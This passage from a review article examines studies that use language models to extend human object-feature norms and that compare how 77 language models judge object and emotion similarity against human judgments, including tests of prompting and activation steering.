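Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may consist of false entries, but they cite the high d′ as evidence that the models are good at telling true pairs from false ones. A high d′ is less reassuring in a table this large, because even a low error rate can produce many false entries. Suppose that six million of the pairs are false. A system that accepted 84% of true pairs and 2% of false ones, as in the worked example above, would add 120,000 false entries, more than a fifth of the finished table. A stricter system that accepted 67% of true pairs and 0.5% of false ones would also have a d′ of about 3, but would add only 30,000.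 The conference paper reports d′ without the two rates behind it, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to NOVA.

The effect of the recheck is also unclear. An average of 700 features for 786 concepts makes about 550,000 entries. FLAN-T5's 534,010 "true" answers and the roughly 16,000 entries from people add up to almost exactly that number, so GPT-4o can have rejected hardly any answers. Yet the recheck clearly improved FLAN-T5's score in the trial, so it should have removed a fair number of entries. Either GPT-4o accepted nearly everything in the full table, or the average of 700 describes the table before the recheck. The conference paper doesn't give the number of rejections, which would show which explanation is right.

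### The triplet test

The researchers next tested whether the fuller table matches how people judge similarity. They made 1,424 triplets for which NOVA and the human-only table implied opposite answers. For example, the accordion is closer to the flute than to the geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the human-only table. Thirty-one students at UW–Madison judged all the triplets, and the majority judgment matched NOVA on 86.2% of them. It matched FastText, an older method that represents each word based on the words that appear around it, on 60.4%.

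NOVA's 86.2% comes only from triplets on which the two tables disagreed, so it doesn't measure general accuracy. The human-only table must have scored 13.8% on the same triplets, far worse than guessing, and would surely do better on ordinary questions. The comparison with FastText is also slightly uneven. The researchers looked for concepts whose distances differed most between the two tables, which favours triplets on which NOVA has a strong preference, but they did nothing similar for FastText.

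The human-only table was also a weak baseline. Each of the 50 participants described at most 75 concepts, so fewer than five people on average described each concept, compared with up to 30 in the well-known norms of 541 nouns. The random sampling then discarded more than half of the features. The resulting table put an accordion nearer to a geyser than to a flute, so it evidently missed much of what the participants knew.

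Most importantly, nobody had verified the human-only table. The test therefore compares a verified table with an unverified one, and verification would probably have helped whether people or models did it. A comparison with a table that people had verified would be more informative. The 2023 FLAN-T5 paper made that comparison, and there the human table did better when both options were close to the target. NOVA's procedure is better than FLAN-T5 alone, so it may have closed that gap, but the conference paper doesn't report results for close comparisons separately. NOVA's result does establish that models can do the verification well enough to be useful, at a scale where few laboratories could afford to pay people to do it.

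The test is also a better check on the table as a whole than on its individual entries. A few dozen scattered errors among 700 features will barely change which of two objects is closer to a third. If a model wrongly gives the same property to every musical instrument, the error might even improve the predictions. Researchers who need similarities can therefore rely on NOVA more than those who need to know whether people think an object has a particular property.

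### Does the table still describe human knowledge?

Suresh and colleagues say that their norms record human knowledge, because people supplied all the features and the models were used only to identify which other objects have them. Norms that a model writes from scratch, they say, can include facts that few people know and made-up properties. They conclude that human knowledge of objects is richer than earlier norms suggested.

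This is convincing for features like the long neck, because anyone who can picture a beer bottle can agree that it has one, even if they would never have listed it. It is less convincing for specialist knowledge. If one participant writes that a lizard is ectothermic (cold-blooded), a model can correctly extend the feature to every reptile and fish in the table, including some that most people would be unsure about. Those entries would be correct, but they wouldn't record what people know. Conversely, all four Belgian raters had accepted that a rooster lays eggs, so a faithful record of their beliefs would include that error.

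It was reasonable to leave the pairs on which people disagree out of the scoring, but the finished table still has a 1 or a 0 for each of them. If the sample is typical, more than 2.5 million cells have no single human answer, and nobody has tested the models on them. Some of the disagreement is probably carelessness. If five people all know the answers but each slips on one question in twenty, they will disagree on 23% of pairs. Even so, a table that recorded the share of people who would say yes would describe human knowledge better than one with only ones and zeros.

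Sensory features may need separate checks. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* compared language models' ratings of thousands of words with people's, and found much better agreement on qualities such as emotion, concreteness and familiarity than on taste, smell, touch, hearing and sight. NOVA's participants were explicitly asked for appearance and smell. The models may do better in NOVA, because answering true or false to whether a lemon is sour is easier than rating how strongly the word evokes taste, but a single d′ for all features cannot show whether they do.

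Other researchers have adopted similar methods. *Seeing What Tastes Good* used a language model to fill in an older set of norms for 1,854 objects, for much the same reason as NOVA. *SCRIBE* (2026) starts from human ratings of 535 words on 65 properties and uses language models to extend them to words in context. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) is a practical guide to using models alongside human ratings. No independent team appears to have published a study that uses NOVA or checks its entries. Researchers could settle much of the doubt by asking people whether a few thousand of the entries that the models added, including contested ones, are true.

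## Which models judge similarity as people do

In the NOVA project, language models judged single properties, and the results were checked against human similarity judgments. In Studdiford's two 2025 studies, models judged similarity themselves. Suresh and Mukherjee contributed equally to both studies. The May study tested whether models can switch between two kinds of similarity, as people can. The October study compared 77 open models to find which model features are associated with human-like judgments.

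### Round objects

The first study, by Studdiford and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model, some through the wording of the prompt and others by altering the model's internal activity. It used 46 roughly spherical objects, a mix of plants and artefacts of various sizes. The set comes from *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control* (2024), in which Giallanza, Campbell and colleagues built a computer model that learns both what things are and which part of that knowledge a task requires.

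People and models answered triplet questions about the objects, judging by size or by kind. A question might be whether an orange is more like a baseball, the right answer by size, or a watermelon, the right answer by kind. The researchers made these two answers conflict in every question, so no person or model could do well on both tasks without switching between size and kind. They then made a two-dimensional map from each set of answers. The models were Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion.

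When the prompt asked only which option was "most similar", the models leaned towards judging by kind. Their maps had Procrustes correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the human kind map and 0.50 to 0.57 with the human size map. The original version of the paper made this lean look larger, reporting an R² (the square of the Procrustes correlation) of only 0.02 with the size map. People may also lean towards kind, but the human participants always had a stated basis for their judgments, so the study can't show which way they would lean without one.

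### Four ways to steer a model

The simplest method is prompting. The researchers told the model to choose the most similar item "in terms of size" or "in terms of kind", sometimes after showing it about 15 worked examples.

The other three methods change the model's internal activity. As a model reads a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of text. The researchers altered the activation for the last piece of the question, just before the answer.

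To make a task vector, the researchers give the model 14 solved questions, all answered by size, followed by one unsolved question. They copy the activation at the end of this text and paste it over the activation at the same point in a new question that has no examples. If the copied activation carries the rule "judge by size", the model should apply it to the new question. The researchers tried every layer on 200 questions and kept the one that worked best.

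Difference-in-means, or DiffMean, subtracts the average activation for examples answered by kind from the average for examples answered by size. This cancels whatever the two sets of examples share, so the difference should point from kind towards size. The researchers then add this difference to the activation for a new question.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation into a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognisable ideas. The team took the feature most active in 20 prompts about size, multiplied it by 50 and added it to the activation in the model's twentieth layer. They did the same with prompts about kind. They could test this only on the smaller Gemma, because it already had a suitable autoencoder.

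Prompting gave more correct answers than the internal methods in all three models, for both size and kind. Its maps for kind were also more human-like, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.26 to 0.66 for the internal methods. Its maps for size were not reliably more human-like.

| Correlation with the human map | Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, neutral question | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
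| Kind, asked about kind | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Size, neutral question | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Size, asked about size | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Size, asked with worked examples | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Compared with a neutral prompt, asking about kind improved the match with human judgments only modestly in the Gemma models and not at all in Qwen. Much of the match that prompting achieved on kind was therefore present before any steering. Asking Qwen about size made its map less like the human size map than a neutral prompt did.

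The questions used with the internal methods contained only the three items in a fixed format, with no written instruction, while even the neutral prompt explained the task. This difference may account for some of the internal methods' poor performance. The result still matters for anyone who hopes to control models by editing their activity, because a plain written instruction worked better and took far less effort. But the models tested were of modest size, and the two instructions were fairly easy.

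### Right answers from a different map

A model can answer size questions well and still organise the objects differently from people. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that people never quite ignore what kind of thing an object is, even when told to judge by size. Some prompted models, however, seem able to ignore it almost completely.

Suppose there are only four objects: a cherry, a marble, a pumpkin and a beach ball. On the human size map, small and large objects are 4 units apart, but plants and artefacts are also 3 units apart, because the kind of object has affected the map too. The cherry is 3 units from the marble and 4 from the pumpkin, so the map still gives the right answer by size, as it does for every such question about the four objects. Now take a model that uses size alone, and so puts the cherry and marble at one point and the pumpkin and beach ball at another. It also gets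 every question right, but R² is only 0.64 because the human map has a second direction that the model's map lacks.

Accuracy and alignment with human judgment are different measures, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A model that ignores what kind of thing an object is would be more useful to a shopper who wants to know what will fit in a basket, but a psychologist who wants to model the shopper needs one that judges as the shopper does.

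Leakage probably explains only part of the gap. Qwen's correlation of 0.34 is an R² of about 0.11, so if its map were a perfect ordering by size, size would account for only about 11% of the human map, and people with a map like that would get most of the size questions wrong. Qwen must also have differed from people in some other way, perhaps by making more mistakes. The method may add to the gap too, because a pure ordering by size needs only one dimension, and the second dimension of the model's map could fill with noise.

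### Comparing 77 models

The October study, since revised, used a much broader set of objects and a single, neutral kind of similarity. The team chose 128 objects from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects such as badgers, baklava and odometers. They turned each model's answers to 35,000 triplet questions into a map with about 30 dimensions. For the human map, they used an existing embedding built from 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects.

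Even the best model, a tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, had an R² of only 0.49. Some of the shortfall may arise because the human participants saw photographs, while the models had only words. Some of the words are ambiguous, such as "bow", "tank", "fly" and "wrap". A photograph shows whether a bow is a ribbon or a weapon, but a model given only the word might pick the wrong meaning.

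The researchers then related the scores to the models' features, first separately and then together in one regression, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor and was associated with an R² about 0.13 higher.

| Feature of the model | On its own | With the others included (β) |
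|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher alignment | 0.13 |
| Width of the processing blocks (MLPs) | *r* = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Length of each word's vector | *r* = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Longest text the model can take in | *r* = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Attention dimensionality | *r* = 0.30 | not significant |
| Number of parameters | *r* = 0.45 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | *r* = 0.33 | not significant |
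| Training on images | no effect | −0.102 |

In the latest version, the abstract lists larger attention-head dimensionality among the strongest predictors, but in the body it is no longer significant once the regression includes the other features. The body is more reliable here because it contains the analysis.

Training on images made no difference on its own and was associated with slightly lower alignment in the regression, although it might be expected to help because people learn what objects are partly by looking at them. The sample contained few models trained this way, so the result is weak evidence that images do harm, and better evidence that image training, as developers practised it in these models, brought no large benefit.

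The team repeated the comparison with 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "alienation". Instruction tuning, wider layers and longer context again predicted closer agreement with people, so the main pattern extends beyond things that can be photographed. It also held when the team reran the analysis on 10,000 random selections of 50 models.

### What instruction tuning changes

Most of this evidence is correlational. Developers change several features at once, so a newer model is likely to have wider layers, longer context and better training data. Context length is the clearest example of the problem, because a triplet question is a line or two long and being able to read a whole book can hardly help a model answer it directly. The researchers suggest that the benefit may come from the later training that usually accompanies long context.

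The case for instruction tuning is stronger than the case for layer width, because many models exist in versions with and without tuning, and no comparable pairs exist for width. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.14 before tuning and 0.46 after. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters went from 0.10 to 0.46. There are exceptions, such as an early Falcon model that got worse after tuning.

The team also measured models that a few developers publish at several stages of this later training. Average R² was 0.27 for the base models, 0.33 after training on example answers, 0.37 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.36 after a last stage that rewards correct solutions to checkable problems. One of the four series in this average looks mislabelled, because the score given for the Llama base model matches the one listed elsewhere in the paper for Tulu 3, a fully trained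 model built on Llama. Without that series, the first two stages still raise the score in every case. The last stage barely changed the larger OLMo model's score and lowered the smaller one's from 0.36 to 0.24.

Tuning very probably raises the score, but it is less clear whether it reorganises the model's concepts or only teaches the model to answer the question. A base model has learned to continue text, and it could reasonably continue a triplet question with another question. If its answers are close to random, the map built from them will be too, even if the model distinguishes the concepts well.

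The scores suggest that this happened often. Even a random map would score above zero, because with about 30 dimensions and only 128 objects, the fitting procedure has enough freedom to give two unrelated maps an R² of up to about 0.17, depending on how evenly their points are spread. Fourteen models scored between 0.08 and 0.11, which looks like the range that chance alone would produce. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B is one of them, yet its tuned version came fifth overall. It seems unlikely that the model acquired all its human-like concepts from training to follow instructions.

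Studies of models' internal representations support the same conclusion. Shani and colleagues found human-like categories inside every model they tested. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (2025) reports an even closer match, using a method that identifies the neurons responsible for a concept such as "cat" and compares their activity across concepts. Representations measured this way agreed with human similarity data about as well as people agree with each other. This result is hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.49 unless much of the gap is between what a model represents and what it answers.

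Studdiford and colleagues have some evidence that tuning changes a model's concepts. After tuning, items in the same category lie closer together on the map and different categories lie farther apart. But the same change would appear if the model had only started answering sensibly, since random answers blur every category. The researchers held back 20% of each model's answers for testing, and these could help settle the question. If a base model's map can't predict the held-back answers, the model's answers were mostly noise, and its low score is weak evidence about its concepts.

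### Benchmarks and GPT-5.4

Developers usually judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Models' alignment with people correlated at 0.74 with their scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, and at 0.71 with their scores on a broad test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.68 for a test of following instructions, as one would expect if alignment scores partly reflect the ability to answer as asked. It was only 0.36 for MuSR, which requires many steps of reasoning about long stories.

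Even the highest of these figures leaves nearly half of the variation in alignment unexplained. In the revised paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was less aligned with people than some open models that do worse on benchmarks. Instruction tuning can't explain this, because GPT-5.4 follows instructions very well. The result fits the point about the round objects, that a system can get better at tasks without organising things more as people do. GPT-5.4 is only one model, though, and it is no longer OpenAI's newest.

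A single task is also a narrow basis for ranking models. GPT-3's results varied with the task in the 2023 study, so the models that do best on triplets might not do best on features or ratings.

### Do larger models come closer to people?

In the 77-model study, larger models were more human-like on average, but size was not a significant predictor once the regression included other features. The trend was nearly absent among the tuned Gemma 3 models, which scored 0.44, 0.43 and 0.46 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

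Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found a clearer trend, with larger models agreeing better with people on eight of ten dimensions of word meaning, including space and time. They found no reliable improvement on the other two, emotion and animacy (how far a word relates to living beings and agency). They had 20 people rate each of 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs from recorded stories on all ten dimensions. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words under the same instructions.

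A flat trend can mean that no model did well or that even the smallest one did. Hong and colleagues' brain recordings help to separate these possibilities. They recorded the brain activity of one storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well the word ratings explained the way the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. Overall, the models' ratings explained about as much as the human ratings did. But the pattern across the ten dimensions differed, most of all for animacy, and emotion showed the least overlap between models and people.

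Hong and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that emotion and animacy depend on bodily and social experience that text can't fully supply. In the 77-model study, however, wider and tuned models came closer to people, at least in judging which emotions are alike. Both results can hold because the two tasks differ. A model could learn from text that dread is closer to fear than to joy, and still differ from people over how much emotion a word such as "door" or "father" carries.

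The Mandarin study can't isolate the effect of size either. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its GPT models, so Hong and colleagues ranked the five by outside estimates, and they caution that the ranking is a proxy for general capability. The models also differ in training data and tuning, whose effects the 77-model regression is meant to separate.

The answer can depend on which part of a model researchers measure. Several earlier studies found that larger models predict human reading behaviour worse than smaller ones. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) traces this to those studies' reliance on the models' final layers. Predictions from the inner layers of larger models fit the human data at least as well as those from smaller models.
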